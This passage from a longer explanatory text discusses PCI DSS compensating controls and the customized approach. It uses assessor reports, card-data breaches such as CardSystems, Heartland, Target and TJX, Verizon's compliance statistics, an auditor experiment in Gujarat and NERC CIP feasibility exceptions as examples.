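Version 1.2 included the six-part Compensating Controls Worksheet as Appendix C. The 2006 standard had no such form, although it may have appeared in the separate audit procedures that version 1.2 merged with the standard. The Council supplied a completed example about a fictional Company XYZ, whose stand-alone Unix servers each needed a shared "root" login, the account with full control of the machine. But PCI DSS required a unique user name for everyone. Company XYZ therefore had staff log in from their own desktops and switch to root with the SU command, which recorded who had used it.

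The example is useful for showing how to fill in the form, but the control looks rather weak. A log of this kind normally records who switched to root and when, but not what they did next. If two administrators were using root when somebody deleted a file, the log might not show which of them did it. PCI DSS already required companies to link all root access to individual users, so the log probably did not go "above and beyond". In the worksheet, Company XYZ "is going to require" staff to use the command, but a planned control does not count as in place.

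### An assessor's report on a Cisco design

Companies seldom publish their assessment reports, but Cisco published one on a network design that it marketed to retailers. Verizon Business (2009) examined the design in a Cisco laboratory in 2006 and 2007, then compared the results with version 1.2 of PCI DSS. The laboratory processed no live card payments, so the report shows how an assessor reasoned about substitute safeguards but not how they performed in a real shop.

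The point-of-sale system in the design encrypted or truncated the card numbers it stored, so Cisco did not need a substitute for Requirement 3.4 there. However, one of the encryption products, RSA File Security Manager, had a single security administrator account that nobody could rename or delete, and anyone who managed security in the program had to use it. Like Company XYZ, Cisco could not give each administrator a separate user name.

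Verizon Business accepted Cisco's substitute. Administrators reached the program through a remote connection, so the system could capture their individual logins before they used the shared account. Cisco also installed monitoring software that restricted and logged access to the program. Cisco could therefore trace use of the shared account to a person, which is the main purpose of separate user names. This control was stronger than Company XYZ's log because it also restricted who could open the program.

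The assessor, Verizon Business, was stricter about passwords. It marked RSA File Security Manager and another program as not meeting the requirement to change passwords every 90 days, because neither could force users to do so. It suggested "reasonable compensating controls": a written password policy, manual checks that people were changing their passwords, and internal firewalls around the machines. It was presumably stricter because these were suggestions for retailers that bought the design, whereas Cisco had already set up the controls on the shared account.

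The suggestions also vary in strength. PCI DSS already required businesses to have password policies, so a written policy would have added little. The firewalls would have added protection, but they would not have limited how long a stolen password worked. The manual checks came closest to replacing the missing feature, as long as somebody kept doing them. For programs that could not log out idle users, Verizon Business suggested a screensaver that locks the computer, which has almost the same effect.

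Cisco also wanted to know whether its monitoring software could replace anti-virus software. Verizon Business recommended installing anti-virus software anyway. It thought Cisco's program, combined with firewalls and restricted internet access, could deal with most common risks, but it would not approve the substitute in advance for every retailer. Approval would depend on the retailer's systems, how it had configured the program, and "the opinion of the individual assessor".

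## Card companies breached after passing an assessment

CardSystems Solutions passed a security assessment in June 2004, and a hacker broke into its network three months later. Heartland Payment Systems and Target also suffered large thefts of card data soon after passing assessments. Critics of the card industry often cite these cases as evidence that assessors are too lenient. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of these breaches involved a bad compensating control, because companies keep their assessment reports confidential.

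### CardSystems and the bank that sued its assessor

CardSystems obtained approval for card purchases on behalf of about 119,000 merchants. It sent each request to the bank that had issued the card and returned the bank's answer to the merchant. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of CardSystems Solutions, Inc* (2006), the company had been storing those answers since 1998, for up to 30 days at a time. They contained data from the card's magnetic stripe, including a security code that banks use to check that a card is genuine.

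In September 2004 a hacker used SQL injection against the company's website to install programs on its network. From November, the programs collected magnetic stripe data and sent it out every four days. Banks began to notice fraudulent purchases in early 2005, and the losses totaled several million dollars. The purchases were made with counterfeit cards that carried complete and accurate stripe data, so the cards looked genuine when a shop asked for approval.

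The assessor, Savvis, used Visa's Cardholder Information Security Program (CISP), a set of rules that came before PCI DSS. Merrick Bank, an acquirer for about 125,000 merchants, sued Savvis in May 2008. The bank's allegations appear in *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al* (2010), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona on whether the suit could continue. Merrick said it had refused to let CardSystems process payments until CardSystems was certified. Savvis then recommended that Visa recognize CardSystems as in "Full Compliance", Visa listed it, and Merrick let it start processing payments.

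Forensic investigators estimated after the breach that hackers might have taken up to 40 million card numbers. They also found that CardSystems had already been storing unencrypted card data for more than five years when Savvis issued its report. Merrick had to pay about $16 million to the card brands, which passed the money to the banks that had issued the cards, according to *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (Navetta, 2009), a lawyer's analysis of the complaint.

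Savvis might have known about the unencrypted data and accepted another safeguard in its place. It concluded that CardSystems had "sufficient security solutions" and operated consistently with "the intent of CISP". An assessor might use those phrases to describe a substitute, but might also use them for a company that followed every rule. Neither the ruling nor the FTC's complaint mentions a compensating control, and the assessment report is under seal, so the documents show that CardSystems passed but not whether Savvis accepted a substitute.

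If Savvis did accept a substitute, it was a poor one. It would probably have failed the conditions that the card companies published in September 2006 for leaving card numbers unencrypted. The FTC accused CardSystems of not limiting access between its computers, not using cheap and readily available defenses against SQL injection, and doing too little to detect intruders.

Merrick also questioned how closely the assessors had looked. It said that Cable & Wireless, which did the earlier part of the assessment, had spent three days in Arizona in 2003. At a hearing, Merrick reduced this to one day. It added that nobody from Savvis was on site in 2004. Savvis replied that Merrick's own forensic investigator had needed only three days on site. That is a fair point about the length of the visit, but the investigator did find the unencrypted data.

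Merrick's main legal problem was that Savvis had worked for CardSystems and probably had no contract with the bank. Under Arizona law, someone who carelessly gives out false information is liable only to the people, or the limited group, that the information was meant to guide. Judge Cindy Jorgenson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona had already dismissed similar claims against Savvis in *Cumis Insurance Society Inc v. Merrick Bank Corporation et al* (2008). Cumis insured credit unions that had issued some of the stolen cards, and Savvis had told them nothing beyond what it had told every other participant in the Visa and MasterCard systems.

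Savvis argued that Merrick was in the same position, because any acquirer might have decided to work with CardSystems. It also pointed out that every page of its report was marked "Not for redistribution". Merrick said it was one of only seven banks that had sought a relationship with CardSystems, and that it had made certification a condition. In January 2010 the judge allowed the suit to go ahead. At that stage she had to assume that Merrick's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Savvis had been careless.

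Navetta thought a victory for Merrick could make card assessors more like accountants, with professional insurance, higher fees and closer scrutiny of their work. Assessors might then have a reason to be strict, because a bank that relied on a bad report could sue the assessor even though the merchant had hired it.

The threat of liability would probably do less to make assessors strict about compensating controls. Navetta pointed out that a plaintiff may struggle to prove an assessor's statement false when the rules leave room for interpretation, and that an assessor whose opinion was reasonable may not be liable at all. Overlooking millions of unencrypted card numbers is an obvious mistake, but an assessor who decides that a firewall gives a "similar level of defense" to a patch can usually find another assessor who would have agreed.

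Pay By Touch bought CardSystems' assets in December 2005, and the proposed FTC settlement required the new owner to have an outside security audit every other year for 20 years, as Digital Transactions reported.

### Heartland and Target

Heartland, another payment processor, announced its breach in January 2009. Federal prosecutors later charged Albert Gonzalez and two accomplices with stealing about 130 million card numbers from the company. According to the indictment, the attack began with SQL injection in late December 2007. Heartland passed its annual assessment in April 2008, when the attackers were already inside its corporate network.

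Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, told CSO magazine in 2009 that the assessments had been of no value because they had led the company to believe it was secure. He complained about what the assessors had missed, not about their approving a compensating control, and the prosecutors did not mention one either. As with CardSystems, the public record shows that Heartland passed an assessment but includes nothing about a compensating control.

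The attackers had to get from the corporate network to the systems that handled payments. Deciding whether the two are separate enough to limit the scope of an assessment is much like deciding whether a firewall makes up for a missing patch. An assessor's mistake about isolation can therefore harm a company that has never filled in a compensating control worksheet.

Thieves copied about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target's tills between 27 November and 15 December 2013. Target's chief executive said the company had been certified as compliant that September. According to a March 2014 report by US Senate Commerce Committee staff, the thieves used login details stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor to enter Target's network, then worked their way to the tills. Target's security software raised alarms during the attack, but nobody acted on them in time.

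After the breach, Target hired Verizon to test its network. The journalist Brian Krebs obtained the results and described them in 2015. Verizon's testers found little to stop them from moving around the network once they were inside. They hacked a deli scale in one store and used it to communicate directly with cash registers in another.

The shop with the unpatched server relies on isolation and monitoring. Target was supposed to have both as ordinary safeguards, and both failed within three months of an assessment. The Senate staff did not trace the breach to a compensating control, but the case suggests that an assessor should test isolation by trying to break through it and find out what people do with the alerts they receive.

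Two banks sued Target and Trustwave, a security firm they said was responsible for the retailer's security. Trustwave denied having monitored Target's network, and the banks withdrew the suit within days, so the case produced no ruling on what an assessor owes to the banks that rely on its work.

### TJX put off an upgrade

Managers at TJX, which owns T.J. Maxx and Marshalls, knew about a security weakness and discussed whether to accept it, so this was not a case of a company passing an assessment and then being surprised by a breach. Thieves broke in through a store's wireless network in July 2005 and were able to steal card data until December 2006. TJX said they had taken 45.7 million card numbers, while banks that sued the company later put the figure at more than 94 million.

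The stores protected their wireless traffic with WEP, an old form of encryption that attackers could break quickly, although a stronger replacement called WPA was already available. In court filings, the banks quoted internal emails from November 2005 in which TJX's chief information officer suggested cutting the WPA upgrade from the next year's budget. He acknowledged that WPA was the best practice, but thought TJX could comply with PCI DSS without it, and asked his colleagues to agree that the risk was small. One replied that waiting would mean taking a risk to save money and hoping that nobody broke in.

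The chief information officer was partly right about the rules. The 2004 version of PCI DSS required companies to use WPA if their equipment could run it, and most of the stores' equipment could not run it without changes. But the standard also barred companies from relying on WEP alone, so a store that kept WEP had to add another layer of encryption, such as a virtual private network.

The emails therefore describe risk acceptance. The only justification TJX gave for the extra risk was saving money. If it had encrypted the card data separately until the stores got WPA, it would have had a substitute safeguard to show an assessor. The banks also said that TJX had failed nine of the twelve main PCI DSS requirements.

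The thieves had already been inside the network for about four months when the managers wrote the emails, so a quick upgrade could not have prevented the break-in. It might have cut off one of the routes the thieves were using, possibly before most of the thefts took place.

Visa also knew that TJX was behind on compliance. In a December 2005 letter that came out in the lawsuit, Visa agreed to suspend fines until the end of 2008 as long as TJX kept working on its problems. That gave TJX three more years without having to substitute other controls for the missing safeguards.

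### How often companies use compensating controls

The best available figures on how common compensating controls are come from Verizon, which carries out card assessments and regularly reports the results. Verizon (2015) believed it was the first to analyze how companies used these controls.

The Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) figures below give the share of organizations that used at least one compensating control.

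| Year | Share using at least one |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 37.5% |
| 2016 | 30.2% |
| 2017 | 41.8% |
| 2018 | 20.6% |
| 2019 | 24.7% |
| 2020 | 30.1% |
| 2021 | 22.2% |
| 2022 | 17.6% |
| 2023 | 25.4% |

Compensating controls appear to be an ordinary part of card security. If a quarter of companies use them, there is a better than even chance that at least one of three companies chosen at random does. So even if someone unsealed the reports on CardSystems, Heartland and Target and found a compensating control in one of them, that alone would not show that the control contributed to the breach.

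In 2023, 15.9% of organizations used a substitute under Requirement 6, which covers secure systems and software. The figure was 9.5% for Requirement 8, which covers identifying users and controlling logins, and 7.9% for Requirement 11, which covers security testing. Only 1.6% used one under Requirement 3, which includes the rule on encrypting stored card numbers. No organization in the sample used a substitute for encrypting card data sent over public networks, restricting access to those who need it, physical security, secure settings or security policies.

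Many of the compensating controls under Requirement 6 substitute for patching. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) found that 13.9% of organizations had used a compensating control in 2020 for the rule on protecting software from known vulnerabilities, so the shop with the unpatched server is a fairly typical case. The Council collected far more examples for logins than for secure systems in its questionnaire. The two sources don't necessarily conflict, because a company can have several compensating controls under the same requirement, and Verizon counts that company only once.

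### Where Verizon's figures come from

Verizon gathers its data from assessors. Five other assessor firms contributed to the 2024 edition: Control Gap, GM Sectec, Integrity360, MegaplanIT and Online Business Systems. Before sending in its results, each firm removed anything that could identify its clients. The assessments came from the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.

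The firms in the sample are volunteers. Verizon doesn't know what share of the world's assessments they represent, and doesn't claim that its findings hold for all organizations. Small merchants that fill in a self-assessment questionnaire are missing, because every organization in the data had an assessor write a Report on Compliance. Those merchants can approve their own compensating controls, so knowing how often they do would be particularly useful.

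The reports are also interim. Assessors write them some months before the final annual assessment, so they are useful for finding safeguards that have lapsed during the year. But a company might add a compensating control before its final assessment, or the assessor might reject one that appeared in the interim report.

The samples are also small. Verizon's totals and percentages are consistent with about 35 organizations in 2022 and about 65 in 2023. The share using a substitute under Requirement 6 rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2023, which probably means an increase from one organization to ten. Verizon considers the 2021 results unreliable because the pandemic reduced the number of assessments.

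All the 2023 data concerns version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS, which the Council retired in March 2024, so it can't show what happened once companies moved to version 4.0 and its customized approach. Verizon says that using compensating controls is not bad in itself, though they take extra work to design, document and check. Its data counts these controls but does not show how many were effective.

### Whether a breached company was ever compliant

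The card industry's standard reply to cases like Heartland's is that no breached company has turned out to be compliant with PCI DSS at the time of the breach. Ellen Richey, a senior Visa executive, said this in March 2009, and the Council has made the same argument. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) offers some evidence for it. Verizon investigated nearly 300 breaches of card data between 2010 and 2016, and none of the organizations was fully compliant when the breach happened.

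All of them could still have passed an assessment. A company can pass in April and let a safeguard lapse in May, or it can pass because the assessor missed something. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018), Troy Leach, then the Council's chief technology officer, said that organizations find it hard to maintain security in rapidly changing environments.

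One objection is that an investigator can nearly always find a lapse after a breach. Version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS had 417 test procedures. If a careful company had a 99% chance of satisfying each one on a given day, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 1.5% chance of satisfying all of them. Real lapses tend to cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but a company can be very good at security and still not be fully compliant.

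Verizon's data, which is not limited to breached companies, shows that full compliance is uncommon. Only 7.5% of organizations were fully compliant at their interim assessments in 2012. The share rose to 55.4% in 2016 and had fallen to 14.3% by 2023. Nearly all the organizations had passed a previous assessment.

Still, the objection doesn't fully explain why Verizon found none of its 300 breached companies compliant. If compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, and investigators judged breached companies the same way assessors judge others, one would expect more than 20 of the 300 to have been compliant even at the 2012 rate. Compliance may well protect companies, and investigators probably also look harder than assessors do. An assessor has to sample a large network without knowing where the trouble is, while an investigator can start from the server the thieves used and work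 backward.

The figures are consistent with both explanations. In a fairer comparison, the same people would examine breached companies and similar companies that had not been breached, without knowing which were which. This would be hard to arrange because breached companies usually fix things in a hurry.

Figures for a single requirement give a better idea of what went wrong. Requirement 10 covers logging and monitoring. Only 8.4% of organizations with a confirmed breach had it in place at the time, Ciske van Oosten of Verizon told eWeek in an interview about the company's 2018 report. By comparison, 60.3% of organizations had it fully in place at their interim assessments in 2023. The gap may be exaggerated, because the years and samples differ and a breach that went unnoticed for months is itself a sign of poor monitoring. It is still large enough to be worrying, because so many compensating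 controls depend on somebody noticing an attack.

The industry's claim is even harder to test when a company has used a compensating control. Suppose an attacker gets through the shop's firewall and takes over the unpatched server. An investigator could reasonably conclude that the firewall never provided a level of defense similar to the patch's. The shop would then have been non-compliant all along, even though its assessor had approved the worksheet. If investigators reason this way, no breach can count as the failure of a valid compensating control, because they will treat the breach as proof that the control was invalid.

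That reasoning is partly right, because a substitute that an attacker easily defeats was probably too weak. But the standard does not require any safeguard to stop every attack, and even a fully patched server can be breached through an undiscovered flaw. A fair judgment depends on whether the assessor had good reason to accept the control, given the information available at the time. An investigator would need to read the original worksheet and the assessor's notes to determine that.

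### Who disciplines assessors

The Council can discipline the assessors it trains. It can ask an assessor firm for samples of its reports, with the clients' details removed, and for the working papers behind them. If the work is poor, the Council can put the firm into remediation, a period of closer supervision that it marks on its public list of assessors. It can also revoke the firm's status, which bars the firm from carrying out PCI DSS assessments.

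These are serious penalties for a firm that depends on this work, but bad assessments are hard to find. The Council doesn't routinely see assessors' reports, and a client whose assessor has approved a weak substitute is unlikely to complain. Poor writing is also easier to spot in a sample of reports than poor judgment. A reviewer can tell that a worksheet has no validation section, but not whether the firewall it describes blocks the office computers.

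Assessors may not assess controls they helped to build, but this rule does not stop a merchant from choosing a firm with a reputation for being lenient, or from changing firms after a strict assessment.

### The Gujarat experiment

Many people suspect that auditors go easy on the clients who pay them, but this is hard to prove because strict and lenient auditors may attract different clients. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan avoided this problem by running an experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

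Many industrial plants in Gujarat had to have a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported the results to the state regulator. Researchers working with the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

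Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant was within the limit when it was not. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

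The random selection makes it very likely that the new rules caused the change. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant and how much came from the repeat measurements. If the card industry copied only one of these reforms, it might get a smaller effect.

The result may not apply to card assessors for other reasons too. A technician can check a pollution reading by measuring the chimney's smoke again a few weeks later, but no instrument measures whether a firewall gives a "similar level of defense" to a patch, and two honest assessors might disagree. Card assessors may also be more honest to begin with than the auditors in Gujarat, some of whom seem to have made up their readings. A firm that approves a company shortly before a huge breach risks embarrassment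 and perhaps a lawsuit, whereas a false pollution reading might never be discovered.

Random assignment would also have a drawback. An assessor who has worked with a retailer for years knows where its old systems are and what broke last time. A new assessor would need time to learn this and might miss a connection the previous one knew of. But a new assessor has no earlier approval to defend, which could be an advantage when a company asks for the same compensating control for the fifth year in a row.

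The repeat measurements are probably the easiest part to borrow. Each year, an acquirer or card brand could choose a small random sample of approved compensating controls and pay a second assessor to test them without seeing the first assessor's verdict. Much of the evidence is factual. In the shop's case, the second assessor could repeat the connection test and imitation attack recorded in the worksheet. If an office computer reached the payment server, that result would be hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

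## Meeting the objective another way: the customized approach since 2022

Before 2022, a company could replace a PCI DSS requirement with its own safeguard only if a constraint kept it from meeting the requirement as written. In March 2022, the PCI Security Standards Council released version 4.0, which added the customized approach. A company can now design its own control to achieve a requirement's objective instead of using the prescribed method, even without such a constraint.

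According to the PCI Security Standards Council, businesses had asked for this option because new security technology often did not fit the traditional way of meeting the standard. *More Flexibility, More Security* (2026), an article by the German assessor firm usd, gives the example of behavioral biometrics, which checks a computer user's identity from how they type and move the mouse. Companies can still follow the requirements as written, which the Council now calls the defined approach. Compensating controls are part of that approach.

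Most requirements now come with a stated objective, which can be much broader than the requirement. For example, under Requirement 12.3.4, companies must review their hardware and software at least once every 12 months, and the requirement lists what the review must cover. Its objective is for the technology to be up to date and supported by its vendor, with periodic reviews of any plans to replace unsupported systems. A company whose software checks every machine for vendor support each night might meet that objective without the yearly review.

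### The draft that left out compensating controls

In *5 Questions about PCI DSS v4.0* (2019), Emma Sutcliffe, the PCI Security Standards Council's global head of standards, announced that the first draft of version 4.0 would leave out compensating controls. She called the customized approach the "natural evolution" of compensating controls. Since the rewritten requirements would describe outcomes, a company would no longer need a business or technical reason for using a different method. The software vendor Ground Labs understates this plan when it says that the Council considered removing compensating controls.

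The Council invited comments on the draft from 28 October to 13 December 2019 (PCI Security Standards Council, *Request for Comments*, 2019). It received more than 3,000 comments, a record for one of its standards. Holloway's *A View into Feedback from the PCI DSS v4.0 RFC* (2020) reported a lot of feedback on the customized approach but did not mention the plan to drop compensating controls. The final version kept them, and the Council does not seem to have explained publicly why.

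One plausible reason is that the customized approach would not have helped many of the companies that relied on compensating controls. Its final version excludes small merchants that assess themselves and requires more expertise than many companies have. A company with one old server that it can't update may need a substitute for a year or two but not want to hire risk-management staff.

The abandoned plan still causes confusion. SecurityMetrics' *PCI DSS v4.0* (2023), a page from another assessor firm, wrongly says that version 4.0 replaced compensating controls with the customized approach.

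### One requirement on three groups of machines

Under Requirement 5.3.1, companies must keep their anti-malware software current through automatic updates. The objective is to be able to detect and deal with the latest malware. In 2022, Holloway used this requirement to show how one company could apply the defined approach, a compensating control and the customized approach to different machines.

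A supermarket chain might have 300 office computers, all running ordinary anti-malware software that updates itself. The computers meet the requirement as written, so the assessor only has to follow the tests printed in the standard.

The chain also has an old payment server that automatic updates have crashed twice. The vendor won't fix the problem, and because of this constraint the chain uses a compensating control. Staff test each update on a spare machine and install it by hand the same day. New files can reach the server only through another computer, which scans them with up-to-date software.

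The chain's 2,000 tills could run ordinary anti-malware software, but the security team prefers an allowlist, a list of approved programs. The tills block any other program and report each attempt to the team, which examines the program. The team prefers this method because tills rarely need new software and an allowlist can block malware that nobody has seen before. Since no constraint prevents the chain from running the ordinary software, it can't use a compensating control and has to use the customized approach.

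The chain would have to give its assessor quite different evidence for the server and the tills:

| | Server: compensating control | Tills: customized approach |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for not following the requirement | Records of the two crashes and the vendor's refusal to help | None needed |
| Equivalence test | A similar level of defense, going beyond what PCI DSS already requires | The stated objective, with protection at least equal to that of the original requirement |
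| Main documents | A Compensating Controls Worksheet | A controls matrix and a targeted risk analysis |
| Testing | An account of how the control was validated and tested | Methods, dates and results of the chain's own tests, which the assessor follows with new ones |
| Approval within the company | None specified | Senior management |
| Upkeep | A process for maintaining the control | Continuing evidence that the control works, and a new risk analysis at least every 12 months |

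In the controls matrix, the chain describes the allowlist, explains how it meets the objective, and records its tests. The risk analysis is "targeted" because it covers a single requirement instead of the whole business. For the tills, it should cover what happens if an attacker misuses a program already on the list, or if an employee adds a malicious one by mistake. The chain must also show that the tills are at least as well protected as they would be with ordinary software that updates itself. Requirement 12.3.2 makes the analysis compulsory for every requirement that a company meets through the customized approach.

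Schellman, an assessor firm, says in *What you Need to Know About the PCI DSS Customized Approach* (2021, updated 2025) that many companies fill in the risk analysis superficially, without examining the risks that remain. An assessor may reject the control for that reason. Schellman adds that a company can use the same control for several requirements, but the assessor has to validate it separately for each one. The supermarket chain would therefore need more paperwork for the related rules on installing anti-malware software.

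A customized control must fully meet the objective printed in the standard. A compensating control must serve the intent of the requirement, but the PCI Security Standards Council's worksheet lets a company name a different objective.

### Tests that the assessor has to invent

PCI DSS contains no test procedures for customized controls because the Council can't know in advance what companies will build. The assessor has to write tests for each control, run them, and include the tests and results in the Report on Compliance.

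For the tills, the assessor might start a harmless program that isn't on the list and time how long the security team takes to respond. A competent attacker might still take over tills that pass this test, by disguising malware as an approved program or using an approved program to run harmful commands. The assessor should therefore try both of these methods and find out who can change the list.

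TrustedSec's *Big Changes in Store for PCI DSS v4.0 and More*, written before the standard was final, used almost the same control to show how assessors might disagree. One firm might accept an allowlist because it stops malware from running, while another might reject it because it doesn't detect malware. The published objective includes detection, so an allowlist that silently blocked programs would probably fail. The supermarket chain has a better case because its security team examines every blocked program, but the assessor still has to decide whether that counts as detecting malware.

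Under Appendix D of the standard, which sets out the customized approach, the company and its assessor should agree that the control fully meets the objective, and the company should understand the tests the assessor will perform. This lets the company prepare, but so do the printed tests for ordinary requirements. A more serious problem is that perhaps only two or three people have considered whether the tests for these tills are any good, whereas the whole industry can examine and criticize the printed ones.

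usd's article describes a real case. A client chose the customized approach for Requirement 3.4.2, under which technical controls must prevent people from copying or moving card numbers when they work remotely, unless they have explicit permission and a business need. The client submitted a controls matrix, a risk analysis and evidence such as reports of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. usd's team then developed tests and evaluated each measure.

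usd describes the control itself only in general terms. The client organized and documented its remote access and made it subject to an approval process. This would limit who could see card numbers, but the article does not explain what stopped somebody without permission to copy them from doing so. The client may well have had a good answer in its controls matrix. From the published description alone, though, a reader can't tell whether the control was as strong as simply disabling copy and paste.

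The article also credits the solution to close cooperation between the client and its assessors. usd says that such projects need two assessors, one to advise and another to test. Holloway allows for such help but warns that a company that needs an assessor to design its control may not be a good candidate for the customized approach, because it may struggle to keep the control working.

### Where companies can't use it

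A merchant that completes a self-assessment questionnaire can use compensating controls but not the customized approach. To use the customized approach, it would have to have an outside assessor or a trained internal one write a full Report on Compliance. This prevents the merchant from designing the control, writing the tests and grading the results all by itself. Card brands and acquirers can also impose their own conditions on the approach.

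Organizations can't customize requirements that have no stated objective for a customized control to meet. These include the ban on storing card security codes and many of the extra requirements for organizations that a card brand or acquirer has singled out for closer checking. For example, such an organization has to review its user accounts at least every six months and can't substitute its own method. A company also can't customize the targeted risk analysis, because that would defeat the purpose of requiring one.

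The Council says the customized approach is not meant for a company that discovers during an assessment that it has missed a requirement. A company that uses it anyway will probably face a long delay while it designs and documents the control. Schellman recommends involving the assessor at least three to six months before the assessment.

A company can't use a compensating control to make up for a weakness in a customized one. Suppose the supermarket's security team takes a week to look at the programs that the tills block, and the assessor concludes that the chain can't detect the latest malware. The chain can't submit a Compensating Controls Worksheet to cover the gap. Holloway reasons that the company chose and designed the control itself, so it makes little sense to build an alternative when that design falls short. The chain could hire more people to examine blocked programs, but it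 would have to document and test the improved control as a whole. It could also install the ordinary software instead.

### Both routes for the same requirement

The chain uses both a compensating control and the customized approach for the same requirement, but this doesn't break the rule because it uses them on different machines. The compensating control covers the old server, which has a constraint. The allowlist on the tills has to meet the objective without relying on the server's controls.

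PCI SSC confirmed in its June 2026 announcement that companies may do this if they document each use separately and each use satisfies the applicable objectives. Holloway had said the same in July 2022. Forvis Mazars thinks the clarification will help companies with complex networks, where some machines have constraints that others don't, or where some business units are better at managing risk than others.

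The misunderstanding probably comes from a note in Appendix D, which says that compensating controls "are not an option with the customized approach". Ground Labs took this to mean that a company using the customized approach anywhere can't use compensating controls at all. Under that reading, the supermarket chain would have to give up the allowlist on 2,000 tills because of one old server, or design a customized control for a server that may never be able to meet the objective.

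### Whether companies can now simply choose what they prefer

Because the customized approach doesn't require a constraint, critics could reasonably object that a company can now replace a safeguard just because another is cheaper or more convenient. The Council says the approach is not a "workaround" for companies that want to avoid the requirements. However, Schellman tells clients that they don't need a business justification, and an assessor who can't demand one has little chance of catching a company that uses the approach for a bad reason.

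The Council expects a customized control to "meet or exceed" the security of the original requirement, whereas a compensating control only has to provide a similar level of defense. Documenting and validating a customized control also takes more work.

The shop that skipped a patch to avoid closing early on a Saturday would also have failed under the customized approach, but on different grounds. Its compensating control failed for lack of a constraint, whereas under the customized approach its reason for not patching would not have mattered. But the objective of the patching requirement is that attackers can't compromise a system through a known vulnerability, and the shop's server didn't meet it because seven machines could still reach the flaw.

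It seems better to fail a company for weak protection than for its reason for choosing a different control. A shop that skips a patch is equally exposed whether the reason was a software crash or a busy Saturday. The constraint matters for compensating controls because "similar" protection may be slightly worse than the original, which makes sense to tolerate only when a company has no good alternative. If a customized control is at least as good as the original, the company's motive hardly matters.

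It is hard to know whether a customized control is as good as the one it replaces. The extra paperwork shows that a company has put in effort, but a large retailer with a risk department can produce an impressive risk analysis for a mediocre control. The assessor who has to spot the weakness still works for a firm that the retailer pays. Appendix D also has no equivalent of the "above and beyond" rule, so a company may be able to count safeguards that PCI DSS already requires. The customized approach demands more proof overall, but its strictness depends on the tests that the assessor designs.

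### How many companies use it

No public count of customized controls seems to exist. Schellman expects most organizations to follow the defined approach and advises those that customize to limit the number of requirements they customize, because each one makes the assessment more complex. This suggests customized controls will be less common than compensating controls, which about a quarter of the organizations in Verizon's 2023 sample used.

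Assessors have to record every customized control in an appendix to the Report on Compliance. Acquirers and card brands could probably use a few thousand of these reports to count how many companies use the customized approach and for which requirements. It would be harder to learn whether the controls work as well as the ones they replaced. That would require comparing them on similar machines, such as tills with an allowlist and tills with ordinary anti-malware software.

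## Power-grid equipment that cannot meet the security rules

Owners of power-grid equipment often cannot follow a security requirement as written, unlike a retailer that uses the customized approach because it prefers another control. Substations contain protective relays, devices that cut off a power line when they detect a fault. Manufacturers built many of them to run for decades, before anyone expected hackers to reach them. An old relay may still work perfectly but be unable to lock out someone who keeps guessing its password.

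The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, the security rules for power-grid equipment. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Unlike PCI DSS, the standards are legally binding, and a company that breaks them can face financial penalties. They apply to the organizations, mostly utilities, that own or operate power plants, transmission lines and control centers.

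Some of the rules apply only "where technically feasible". Since 2010, a utility whose equipment can't comply with one of these rules has been able to request a technical feasibility exception. If a regional body approves the request, the utility must protect the equipment by other means, much as a shop does with a compensating control. In March 2026, FERC agreed to let utilities decide for themselves whether their equipment can comply, instead of requesting exceptions, but insisted that they report what they are doing.

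### Two excuses that FERC rejected

FERC approved the first eight mandatory CIP standards in January 2008. NERC's text contained three phrases that a utility could use to depart from a rule. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), usually called Order 706, required NERC to remove two of them and to set conditions for using the third, technical feasibility.

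NERC had told utilities to apply every standard using "reasonable business judgment". The phrase comes from company law, where courts rarely second-guess directors unless they acted fraudulently, in bad faith or with gross negligence. NERC's guidance referred to that tradition, so an auditor who found a badly protected control center might have had to defer to its managers.

FERC thought this made no sense for a shared grid, where an attack on one company's systems can affect everyone else. A utility might reasonably decide that an upgrade would cost its shareholders more than a breach would, but they would not bear the full cost of a blackout in the next state.

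NERC agreed to drop the phrase. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities, said the phrase had only concerned how to comply, not whether to comply. Tampa Electric worried that without it, utilities would have to buy expensive controls that did not improve security. FERC replied that the standards were so general that utilities already had to work out their own solutions, and that they could still consider cost when choosing among those solutions.

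The other rejected phrase was "acceptance of risk". Some requirements allowed a utility that did not take the prescribed action to document either its compensating measures or its acceptance of the risk. It could therefore leave a control system unpatched, record that it accepted the risk, and still comply. TJX's managers made much the same decision about their wireless network, but the card industry's rules did not treat that as compliance.

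Entergy, a utility, defended the option as a long-established practice among senior managers. Others pointed out that no company can eliminate all risk. FERC agreed, but said the question was whether the remaining risk was acceptable for the whole system, and that a utility could not decide this alone.

Two associations of publicly owned utilities made the better argument that complying with a patching rule is sometimes more dangerous than not complying, because a badly tested patch can crash the system it is supposed to protect. FERC responded by widening the meaning of technical feasibility to cover whether a measure was "technically safe and operationally reasonable", as well as whether it was possible. A utility with a risky patch could get an exception, but it would have to offer some other protection and let outsiders examine its reasons.

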